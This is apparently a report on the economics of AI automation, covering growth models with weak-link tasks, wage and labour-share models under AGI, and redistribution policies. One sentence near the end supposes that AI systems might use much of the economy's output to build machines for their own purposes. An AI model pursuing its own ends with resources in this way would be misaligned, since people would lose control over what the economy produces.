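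Another reply is that firms buy whatever is cheapest. An employer who keeps people on out of principle risks losing customers to a rival who doesn't, as the translation bureau would. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson answer that the government influences which option is cheapest, because the United States taxes wages more heavily than equipment and software. Suppose a worker would do a job for $40,000 and a machine would do it for $45,000. If taxes add 25% to the cost of labour and 5% to the cost of machines, the worker costs the firm $50,000 and the machine costs $47,250, so the firm chooses the machine even though it uses more resources. If taxes added 15% to both, the firm would choose the worker, who would cost $46,000 compared with $51,750 for the machine.

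Equal taxes would change a firm's choice only when the costs are close, as they are here. The AI sales agent described earlier cost 1.8% as much per conversation as human staff, and no plausible change in payroll tax would close that gap. Governments could also pay for research into tools for workers, as the three economists suggest, but firms could still buy a cheaper replacement for those workers.

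Companies also turn general models into specialised tools. The software company's support assistant was a language model that its supplier had adapted to one firm's customers, so the support agents got a bounded tool without anyone building an AI system from scratch. Clients want such combinations too. OpenAI's study with Upwork, *Work at the Frontier* (2026), found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and involved more hours, although OpenAI has an interest in that result.

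This reply is less reassuring. The limits on a tool built from a general model are mostly product decisions, and the supplier can loosen them with an update. A company that uses an assistant to suggest replies already has the software, data and customer records it needs to let the AI answer customers directly. Aguirre's proposal would limit the computing power used in training, so it does not depend on how companies later package their models.

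In *The Turing Transformation* (2023), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb object to the distinction between automation and augmentation, because automating one person's skill can give work to others. London's taxi drivers spend years memorising the city's streets. Satellite navigation made that knowledge much less valuable, but it also allowed many people who had never learned the streets to earn money as drivers. Navigation software was a tool for these new drivers and partly a replacement for the established ones, whereas a driverless taxi removes the need for both groups.

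## How economic growth behaves while some tasks still need people

If AI takes over most tasks but not all, growth depends on how much the remaining human tasks hold back everything else. In GitHub's records, a large increase in code led to only a modest rise in releases because people still did the later steps. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the American economy. They call their March 2026 draft preliminary and warn that its numbers may change.

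### Why one perfect machine adds so little

The model treats a country's output as the combined result of many tasks. If Yᵢ is the output of task i and Y is total output, then

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is below 1. Every task is then essential, and total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest task. They call such limiting tasks weak links.

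Take an economy with ten equal tasks and σ = 0.5. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is then −1, and the formula simplifies to

Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Y₁₀)

Suppose total output is 1 divided by the sum of ten fractions, one for each task, and each fraction is 1 divided by that task's output. If each task produces 1 unit, the fractions add up to 10 and total output is 1/10. If a machine then makes the first task infinitely productive, its fraction falls to zero, the other nine add up to 9, and total output rises to 1/9, a gain of only 11%.

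The table repeats the calculation for more tasks and for other values of σ.

| Tasks made infinitely productive | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1.05 times as high | 1.11 times | 1.37 times |
| 5 of 10 | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 9 of 10 | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| All 10 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, and its size depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ were 1 or more, infinite productivity in a single task would be enough for unlimited output.

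In the real economy, tasks differ in size. When a task accounts for a small share of spending, making it infinitely productive raises output by roughly σ/(1 − σ) times that share. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of software, which is about 2% of American output. With σ = 0.5, an infinite supply of software would make the country about 2% richer. With σ = 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain would be below 1%. They also consider AI doing half of all paid work, which is a third of the economy, with infinite productivity. Output would then rise by about 19% if σ is 0.3 and 50% if it is 0.5, and would more than triple if it is 0.75.

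These calculations understate the gain because they leave out people moving from automated tasks to the remaining ones. Suppose people did all ten tasks in the small economy, then one task was automated and its workers spread evenly across the other nine. Each remaining task would produce 11% more, and total output would rise by 23% instead of 11%. If nine tasks were automated and everybody worked on the tenth, output would be 100 times as high instead of 10 times. The calculations for software and for half of all paid work therefore show only the first effect of automation, before people move. Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future include this movement.

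### When a firm hands a task to a machine

In the model, either a person or a machine can do any task, and firms choose whichever costs less per unit. At the translation bureau, a translator who earns £30 an hour checks two documents an hour, which costs £15 a document. Software that costs £24 an hour and checks one document an hour is too expensive. If a better version checks two an hour at the same price, the cost falls to £12 a document and the bureau switches. A rise in translators' pay could also make the bureau switch.

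In the model, machines improve gradually, so a firm automates a task when using a machine costs the same as employing a person. The switch itself therefore saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because productivity at the task then grows at the pace of machines instead of people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American business, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs.

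Automation also concentrates people on fewer tasks. In the model, automating 1% of the tasks that people still do raises labour productivity by 1/(1 − σ) percent, or about 1.4% when σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti find that American business automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year after 1950, which would raise labour productivity by 2.4% a year. By their measure, it actually grew by 2.3% a year. On these figures, people getting better at their tasks and other improvements account for almost none of the growth.

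### How much past growth came from automation

Calculating the 1.7% figure requires a record of which tasks machines did in each decade, and no statistical office keeps one. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches sources and writes a report, to build it. For each industry, the model listed about 150 essential tasks that a person could in principle do, then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. The economists averaged the answers. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950, 55% in 1975 and 81% in 2023.

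Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, and 87% of that growth would have been lost. However much machines improve at some tasks, the tasks they can't do soon limit growth. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1987, car manufacturing would have lost 57% of its later TFP growth, and retail and software about half of theirs.

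The 87% loss of growth depends on σ. The loss would be 57% if σ were 0.1 and 134% if it were 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell. The result depends even more on ChatGPT's estimates of the pace of automation. If the true pace was half of what ChatGPT reported, the advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the paper gives no figure for the lost growth. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. In that draft, freezing automation wiped out essentially all TFP growth.

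The estimate also relies on the assumption that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour as the average task they leave to people. Jones and Tonetti defend this with the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that work people find hard, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines, and vice versa. A second assumption is that inventors in the frozen economy would have improved the same things as before. Inventors who couldn't automate new tasks would surely have put more effort into the old ones, so 87% probably overstates what the country would have lost. Automation could still be the main source of past growth, but its exact share is uncertain.

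### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of each year's output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines faster than they improve people. Firms then automate more tasks, output rises, and the research budget rises with it.

New ideas take more and more effort, which slows this loop. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that American research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort over that time to keep growth steady. Jones and Tonetti take their settings for research from the same study.

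In the slower of the model's two runs, machines keep improving at the rate seen across American business, and growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth.

In the faster run, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, where they outpaced people by 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. The equations stop making sense at that point, since a real economy would run out of something first. The run also starts with 4.2% growth in 2020, about twice what the United States has had since then, so the economy has not followed it so far.

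Economic growth can explode only once no task needs a person. If 3% of tasks always need one, growth speeds up for a while and then falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. They say that helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten class may need people for decades. In their slower scenario, nobody could tell from the next 75 years of growth figures whether such tasks would always need people.

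The results changed with each version. The slower run put output 19% above its trend by 2060 in the January version and 13% above it in the March draft. In the faster run, growth reached just under 10% in the March draft and 13% in the slides Jones presented in May.

### Growth forecasts since 2024

Earlier forecasts covered only ten years. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, or under 1% over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his empirical choices the same year and estimated 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over the decade. Both forecasts were made before the spread of AI agents that finish long tasks alone, so they predate much of the automation that economists now debate.

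Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, reproduce this range and go well beyond it. The paper comes from an institute run by Anthropic, which sells AI, although its lead author, Anton Korinek, and Jones are academic economists. It explains how such forecasts work. The gain in TFP is roughly the product of four numbers: labour's share of income, the share of people's work that AI can affect, the share of that work actually done with AI, and the saving on each piece. With labour's share at 60%, AI able to affect 30% of work, 40% of that done with AI, and a saving of 0.45 in logarithms (a cost cut of about 36%), the gain is

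0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3%. Most disagreements between forecasters are about the last three numbers.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving on each piece | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| GDP growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
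| TFP growth (1% without AI) | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues place Acemoglu's more recent estimate just below the modest scenario. They place Aghion and Bunel's estimate and a 2025 forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model close to the substantial one. They compare the extreme scenario with models of artificial general intelligence such as *GATE* (2025), which derives growth from advances in computing power, algorithms and automation. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. When they surveyed 10,980 American adults, the median answers about AI's abilities and use implied an outcome near the substantial scenario.

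Over half of the extra output in the extreme scenario comes from added capital, mainly computing equipment. GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI, while total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently resources are used, is only 13% higher. The capital stock has to rise more than 50% above its usual path within a few years. Korinek and colleagues admit that ordinary saving would not supply that much capital so easily, and they assume world markets would finance it. If chip factories or power stations can't expand that fast, growth will be lower even if AI is just as capable.

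Weak links also affect pay. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI affects only office and professional work, without rapid progress in robotics. In their extreme scenario, office and professional workers earn 11.5% less than they would have without AI, while everybody else, including electricians and care workers, earns 34% more. This happens because analysis becomes cheap and plentiful while there are too few people to do work such as wiring buildings. Jones points out a similar effect within jobs. Automating most of a radiologist's tasks can raise radiologists' pay because the remaining tasks become more valuable, whereas a driverless car takes over a driver's whole task and pushes drivers' wages down.

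Both papers assume weak links, and Jones worked on both, but growth reaches 2.5% in 2075 in one and 15.4% in 2030 in the other. The gap comes partly from σ, which is 0.3 in one and 0.5 in the other, but mostly from the assumed speed of automation. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of people's present work by 2030, while Jones and Tonetti's historical rate would automate about 7% of it in four years.

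### Is σ really so low?

Jones and Tonetti can't observe σ directly, but they argue that it must be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour, because that elasticity also reflects firms' ability to hand more tasks to machines when costs change. Published estimates of the capital-labour elasticity mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so they use 0.3 for σ. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that estimates based on other evidence, such as how easily one occupation replaces another, range from below 1 to above 1.

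Jones often uses computers as evidence, noting in the abstract of the same essay that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. This comparison rules out a very high σ but not a σ of 1. If σ were exactly 1, a 100-million-fold increase in an input that earns 3% of national income would raise output by only about 74%.

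The share of income that goes to the owners of computers is a better clue. It rose to about 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to about 3%, even as computing power grew rapidly and spread to more tasks. If plentiful computing easily replaced other inputs, its share should have risen. The fall supports a σ below 1, at least for the kind of computing firms used until a few years ago.

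Jones has since given weak links a larger effect. According to Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, the final version says that replacing all cognitive labour, counted there as half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19%. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2, but with a σ of 0.5 the same change would double GDP. Whether the gain is modest or huge therefore depends on σ, which nobody has measured for AI.

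### Production can be redesigned

The list of tasks may also not be fixed. Firms sometimes remove a weak link by reorganising the work so that the task is no longer needed. An office that moves to email, for example, doesn't need a person or a machine to carry memos between floors.

Jones and Tonetti partly allow for this. They treat a task as something people have always had to do, such as tilling a field, and hand tools, oxen and satellite-guided tractors as successively cheaper ways to do it. A clever redesign then counts as progress in automation. However, they asked ChatGPT for tasks that people or machines did in 1950 and still do today. That would leave out tasks that have since disappeared, such as carrying memos, so their data may understate how quickly firms have got rid of human work.

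*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) raises a related objection to the January draft. The model assumes that a new idea improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern, but if one remaining task holds back a trillion dollars of output, companies will spend heavily on automating that task. The objection is persuasive but incomplete, because companies have always had a reason to work on their most expensive bottlenecks, and the historical rate of 1.7% a year already includes their efforts. Growth will exceed the model's prediction only if AI makes such efforts more successful than they used to be. It may, since a general system can learn a new task without anybody designing a new machine.

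Coey also notes that a person and a machine can share a task. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get only 0.5% better a year at the tasks they keep, a number they chose by judgment. Customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour within months, a gain that would take 28 years at 0.5% a year. Economists could also describe that gain as the automation of small parts of the agents' job. Coey's remaining suggestions, that AI might make research itself more productive or improve its own design, are harder to assess. The model does not represent either effect separately, and Coey concedes that suggesting such additions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

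### The pace of automation

The blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects faster change than it predicts. It argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour. It also argues that AI systems became general learners about a decade ago, and that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, were too early to show the effect of this change. It predicts robots that can do general physical work about as well as people by around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

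In the model, if labour's share of income stayed roughly constant, growth of 30% would require firms to automate nearly a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year. The fastest rate that Jones and Tonetti measured in any industry was 4.2%, in computers. Bayesian Investor's main evidence is METR's chart of the length of task that AI can complete alone. That length has risen much faster than any historical trend in automation, but it is weak evidence about work such as nursing or rewiring a house. Jones's counterexample is the driverless car, which took more than twenty years to get from a 2005 desert contest to its present limited service.

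The case for a faster pace is strongest for office work. Companies can copy software at almost no cost, while each robot has to be built, paid for and repaired. Machines will therefore plausibly take over office tasks quickly and physical tasks slowly. In the model, this raises growth for some years, after which growth is limited by how quickly robots take over physical tasks. Korinek and colleagues stop their scenarios at 2030 largely because they don't model robotics.

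Growth would face other limits even if no tasks still needed people. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be one, and Conversable Economist adds land, natural resources and the time that organisations and governments take to change. Jones and Tonetti's equations include none of these, only labour, capital and ideas.

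## Wages and incomes when machines can do every task

In the models discussed so far, people's work stays valuable because some tasks still require it. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models output and pay when no task requires human work. Pascual Restrepo is a Yale economist who has long studied automation with Daron Acemoglu and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. In his model, people still earn wages, possibly higher than before, but almost all income eventually goes to the owners of computers.

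### The two premises

Restrepo treats the economy as a long list of kinds of work, such as growing food, setting broken bones and drafting contracts. For each kind of work ω, the amount done is

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)

For each task ω, L(ω) is the human labour used, Q(ω) is the computing power used, and α(ω) is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. If α is 10 for drafting contracts, then 30 units of computing power draft as many contracts as three people.

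The first premise is that α becomes finite for every kind of work, which is how Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). A machine could then do any work with enough computing power (compute), although the cost might be enormous. He includes physical work by counting energy as part of compute and assuming that computers can control the necessary machines. He also includes care and therapy, because he thinks enough compute could make up for a missing human touch. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked one.

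The second premise is that compute grows without limit. The world's computers could do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980 and 10¹⁸ in 2007, and Restrepo puts today's capacity at about 10²¹. In *Discussion*, their published reply to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that this growth will last. Microprocessors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips. Between 2014 and 2023, algorithmic improvements for language models were worth a 22,000-fold increase in training compute, while more efficient hardware added a 45-fold gain. But algorithms eventually reach theoretical limits too.

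### Why machines end up doing all the essential work

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless people or machines do more of it, or unless it becomes ever more valuable. Producing energy, feeding people, moving goods and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. He calls work supplementary if the amount done can stay fixed while the economy grows. His examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and academic economics.

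Trade theory seems to suggest that people would keep doing some bottleneck work. In the economist David Ricardo's account of comparative advantage, two countries gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each specialises in what it does relatively well. If replacing an hour of nursing takes 100 units of compute and replacing an hour of contract drafting takes 1, machines should draft the contracts while people do the nursing.

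Leaving nursing to people and drafting contracts to machines works only while compute is scarce. If people can supply 1,000 hours of nursing, nursing stays at 1,000 hours while drafting grows with every new computer. An economy that needs both soon gains little from another contract and a lot from another hour of nursing, so firms move some compute into nursing. People keep nursing because it is still their best use of time, but the number of human nurses no longer limits the economy. Restrepo adds that in Ricardo's own example of trade between two countries, only one has to specialise. A large enough country makes both goods, as the machines do here.

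Machines may never take over some supplementary work, because the compute would be worth more elsewhere. A waiter might keep his job for that reason, but his pay can't rise above the cost of the compute needed to replace him, or restaurants would buy the compute instead.

### What a worker earns

Restrepo derives output most simply for the case in which every kind of work is a bottleneck, so that machines do part of everything. Multiplying the first equation by α gives

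α(ω) × X(ω) = α(ω) × L(ω) + Q(ω)

The right-hand side measures all the resources going into a kind of work in units of compute. An hour of nursing counts as 100 units, because 100 units of compute could replace it. Compute can move freely between kinds of work, so output depends only on the total. Restrepo also assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling every kind of work doubles output. Output is therefore a constant multiple of total resources.

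People add the most by doing whichever of their tasks would take the most compute to replace. Restrepo calls that amount of compute the compute-equivalent units, or CEU, of their skill. Output is then

Y = A × (Q + Σ CEU(s) × H(s))

Here Y is output, Q is the economy's total compute, H(s) is the number of people with skill s, and Σ adds up the contributions of all the skills. A is the extra output from one more unit of compute. One more worker with skill s adds A × CEU(s) to output, so in a competitive market that is her wage:

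W(s) = A × CEU(s)

If 100 units of compute can do a nurse's work, and each produces 30p of output an hour, the nurse earns £30 an hour. Buying another computer adds to total output but doesn't change her wage, because machines can do the same work as people. Before AGI, more machines made workers scarcer and more valuable.

#### A thousand times more compute

A numerical example illustrates the effect on the labour share. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the low figure, 8 billion people's brains together perform 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second. Suppose everyone works, a person's CEU equals the operations of one brain, and one brain's worth of compute produces £30,000 of output a year.

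| | Compute equals the human total | Compute is 1,000 times the human total |
|---|---|---|
| Operations a second by computers | 8 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| Output per person | £60,000 | £30.03 million |
| Wage | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Labour share | 50% | 0.1% |

Output per person rises about 500-fold while the wage stays the same. Even the first column is a long way off. Restrepo's figure for compute, 10²¹ operations a second, is based on a 2023 estimate and is equivalent to only about 100,000 human brains. Compute would have to double about 16 times to match all 8 billion.

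Equating skill with brain operations is only an illustration, because a machine might need far less or far more compute than a brain to do the same job. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies large numbers with a tiny fraction of the operations a brain uses. Better algorithms don't necessarily change the wage either. If every kind of work came to need half as much compute, CEU would halve, A would double and the wage would stay the same. The wage falls if algorithms improve faster at a worker's best task than at everything else.

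Wages can also grow if machines do research. Restrepo adds a level of technology, Z, that multiplies all output and improves as compute goes into science. A parameter β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If compute grows at a rate g, technology eventually grows at g/β and output at g + g/β. With compute growing 30% a year and β equal to 3, output grows 40% a year. His formula implies that wages grow 10% a year, since Z multiplies them too, but the labour share still falls towards zero.

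### Would wages end up higher than before AGI?

Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it. If 1% of workers, with the usual mix of skills, moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people did before, they would produce as much per head as the old economy did, assuming constant returns to scale. In a competitive market, the rest of the economy would lose output equal to the wages they had been earning. The move could not raise total output, because a competitive market would already have made any move that did. So these workers must earn at least as much outside the zone as they would produce in it, which is at least the old wage.

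The argument covers workers as a group, so people with some skills can still lose a great deal. It also starts from an economy with no compute, so the guaranteed wage is what people would earn without computers, which could be well below what they earn now. Thompson and colleagues think it unclear whether workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation, and they consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" than Restrepo does.

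The zone also needs land, energy and materials, and AI companies would bid for them. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, Benzell objects that a powerful AI might use up the resources people need before they could do any work.

Wages can fall if production also needs scarce resources, even if they earn only a small share of income. Natural resources earn about 5% of the world's income, according to the economist Philip Trammell in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Suppose they always earn this share and their supply is fixed. In the first column of the table, £3,000 of each person's £60,000 of output would then go to resource owners, and the wage would be £28,500. When compute grows 1,000-fold, the wage falls to about £20,900, a drop of 27%, while resource income rises to about £1.1 million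 per person.

Restrepo acknowledges this problem but replies that the total of wages and income from land would still rise, and that people own the land as well as their labour. In the example, someone with an average share of the world's land becomes a millionaire, while someone who rents her home and owns no land takes a pay cut.

Benzell gave a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and Fradkin gave about 80%. Neither estimate comes from a calculation, but both are reasonable given how much depends on resources that the model omits. Benzell also gave a better than 90% chance of a very large fall in the labour share, perhaps to between 5% and 20%.

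### The path there

Wages could eventually be high but still fall for many people along the way. In one of two extreme paths Restrepo describes, engineers know how to automate a task before there is enough compute to make it worthwhile. Machines then gradually take over a translator's drafting, checking and client meetings, starting with whichever needs the least compute, and her pay changes smoothly.

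On the other path, compute is plentiful but engineers lack the methods to automate some tasks. Each breakthrough lets machines take over a task immediately. A translator might earn £60 an hour because nobody can automate client meetings, then £30 once somebody does, because she has no other scarce task to move to. Total wages can fall on this path, though they never do on the first.

Workers whose tasks remain scarce can earn high wages for a while. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, reports that builders on American data centres earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32% more than builders elsewhere. In Restrepo's model, such a premium lasts only until machines can do the work.

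Thompson and colleagues expect the transition to be slow, because AI may cost far more than a person at many tasks long after it can do them. They cite research suggesting that people would remain cheaper for decades at many visual inspection tasks, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also pointed out that the best AI scored only 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, but by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

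Average pay could be a misleading guide to workers' total income during the transition. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models each job as a bundle of tasks, and the job needs a person as long as any one of its tasks does. Near full automation, total labour income can shrink because few jobs still need a person, while pay in those jobs holds steady or rises. If 100 people earn £40,000 each and later 10 people have jobs, earning £60,000 each, average pay per worker has risen by half and total pay has fallen by 85%.

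### How wages can rise while the labour share falls

A falling labour share does not by itself make workers poorer. The hourly wage equals the labour share times output per hour worked. At the translation bureau, workers first received 60% of £50 an hour and later 43% of £70 an hour, about £30 both times. If output per hour had risen a little more, their pay would have gone up.

Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that automation in rich countries currently raises wages while reducing the labour share. They fitted a standard production formula to data from the United States and eleven other countries. For the United States, they estimate that cutting the labour share by 1%, for example from 60% to 59.4%, raises wages by 2.4%, because output per hour rises by about 3.4%. They calculate that the falling share accounted for about 16% of American real wage growth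 between 1954 and 2019. In the other countries, the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which slowed wage growth.

These estimates deserve some caution. The fitted formula explains less than a quarter of the variation in the American data, and the data from the other eleven countries produced an estimate only when pooled. The estimates also assume competitive markets. If the labour share falls because companies use market power to keep prices high, workers lose directly. The result also concerns average wages, so pay could fall in some industries.

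The result also doesn't extend to a labour share near zero. For a given amount of capital per worker, wages peak at some labour share, and further automation below that share lowers them. In Restrepo's model, wages hold up at a labour share of 0.1% only because growing compute keeps raising output.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives exact conditions for a model with workers, AI and ordinary physical capital. More AI lowers the labour share if the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers is above 1, and raises wages if the elasticity is below 1 divided by physical capital's share of income. If physical capital earns a third of income, both happen when the elasticity is between 1 and 3. In Restrepo's model, machines can replace any number of workers at a fixed rate, so the elasticity is infinite. Wages hold steady there because the model has no other scarce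 input. Adding one, such as the land in the example above, makes them fall.

### Work that customers want from a person

Some customers may want a person to do the work even when a machine could do it as well. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas uses the term "relational sector" for this kind of work, which includes teaching, nursing, childcare, therapy, hospitality, live performance and crafts. His opening example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, then reversed course and hired more baristas after concluding that customers valued hospitality.

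Imas's main argument concerns what people buy as they get richer. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and under 2% do now, because people can eat only so much and spent their rising incomes on other things. He cites an estimate by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that rising incomes account for over three quarters of such shifts between industries, and changing prices for the rest. If AI makes manufactured goods and routine services cheap, he expects people to spend more on things whose value depends on who provides them.

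In one of Imas's own experiments, people offered about twice as much for a product when they learned that randomly chosen others would be unable to get it. In another, human-made art prints gained 44% in value from being one of a kind, but prints made with AI gained only 21%. He argues that the wish to have what others lack is hard to satisfy, so demand for exclusive goods can keep growing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly predicts higher prices for goods with proof of human origin, and a premium for mentoring because people enjoy helping others learn.

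Demand of this kind would remove the limit on wages in Restrepo's model. If no amount of compute could replace a human teacher, his first premise would be false for teaching, and teachers' pay would depend on how much people spent on them. In the second column of the table, output per person is £30 million. If people spent 1% of that on human work, average earnings would be about £300,000, ten times the wage in the table.

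In a comment under the essay, Trammell disputes that the share would not fall. Rich people have always spent more than poor people on human performers, yet today's societies, which are hundreds of times richer than those of the Dark Ages, spend almost none of their income on them. He thinks this is because inventors kept creating new things to buy. AI would speed up invention, and Imas's model leaves out new kinds of goods.

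Imas replies in the essay that he doesn't claim the labour share will rise, only that it won't fall to zero. He adds that the relational sector is much broader than the arts and already employs nearly 50 million Americans. But most of them work in schools, hospitals and restaurants, where no machine has been able to replace them, so their jobs don't show that customers would pay extra for a person if a machine did the work better. In the hiring experiment in the Philippines, most applicants given a choice picked the AI interviewer, but customers on Taobao gave lower ratings to chats that the AI handled alone.

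Demand for human contact probably keeps some paid work alive, but nobody knows how much. Thompson and colleagues give a strong example in sport, where spectators pay to see athletes struggle. Even in sport, a few stars earn most of the money. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* suggests, with some irony, that people would get relational jobs through their relationships.

### Who owns the machines

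In Restrepo's economy, machines could easily supply everyone's material needs without human labour, a situation this report calls automated provision. Whether everyone receives what they need depends on ownership and transfers. Even at £30 million of output per person, somebody with no shares in compute has only her wage. If she is too ill to work, she has nothing unless a relative, a charity or the state provides it.

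Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell puts the American figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. Poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would gain little from automation. If all income came from capital and everybody held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

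The gap could then keep widening. While labour is scarce, inequality from saving partly corrects itself, because each extra machine raises wages and lowers the return on other machines. When robots can operate the machines, that correction stops, and families that save more, or that can invest in private companies closed to small investors, pull further ahead each year.

People would also lose bargaining power, as Brynjolfsson warned when he argued for using AI as a tool. Edhan and Hellman add that automation at first depends partly on workers' savings to fund new machines, but that beyond a certain point, income from existing machines can fund more of them. Thompson and colleagues warn that AI's owners might gain enough political power to decide how much workers receive. Restrepo's wage formula would then no longer apply.

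### Ways to share the income

Restrepo mentions that the income could be shared through a universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone, or by treating compute as a public resource and distributing what it earns. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares a wider range of policies. All of these policies provide money, which may not be enough for people to live well.

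| Proposal | Effect on ownership | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income from a tax on capital, compute or robots | None | Owners can move their capital abroad |
| Equal shares in companies that people can't sell | Spreads it | Existing owners must give up shares, or somebody must buy them |
| Auctioned permits to build computers and robots, with a dividend for citizens | None | Countries must agree on limits and enforce them |
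| Basic income from a consumption tax | None | Raises little if machines use most of what the economy produces |
| Basic income from a tax on AI output | None | AI software may earn a shrinking share of income |
| Basic income from a land tax | None | Natural resources earn only about 5% of income |

#### Basic income and shared capital

The effect of a basic income depends on how the government pays for it and whether it grows. In the example above, £15,000 a year is a quarter of output per person when compute equals the human total. If the payment stays at £15,000 while compute grows 1,000-fold, it falls to 0.05% of output per person. A payment fixed at a quarter of output per person would rise to £7.5 million a year. Growiec and colleagues therefore favour tying payments to income from capital, and they expect its owners to lobby for slower increases.

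Universal basic capital gives everyone an equal stake in companies, so payments grow with profits without a new law each year. Growiec and colleagues find that it is the only policy in their comparison that makes ownership itself more equal. They argue that people must not be able to sell or accumulate the shares, or ownership would become concentrated again. Their model does not estimate how large these effects would be or how people would change their saving and investing, so it is better for comparing the mechanisms than for choosing a tax rate.

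#### What to tax, and when

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, recommend different taxes at different stages. While people still consume most of what the economy produces, they favour taxing consumption. A 25% consumption tax is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% levy on existing wealth. It takes the same share whether people spend now or later, so it doesn't discourage saving. Taxes on robots or data centres would discourage investment, although Korinek and Lockwood see a case for using them earlier to steer inventors towards tools that help workers.

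Later, AI systems might use much of the economy's output to build more machines for their own purposes. A consumption tax would then miss most of that output. Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing the AI systems' capital directly, at a rate equal to people's impatience for consumption, which economists commonly put at around 4% a year. A higher tax would give people more now but leave less capital to produce for them in the future.

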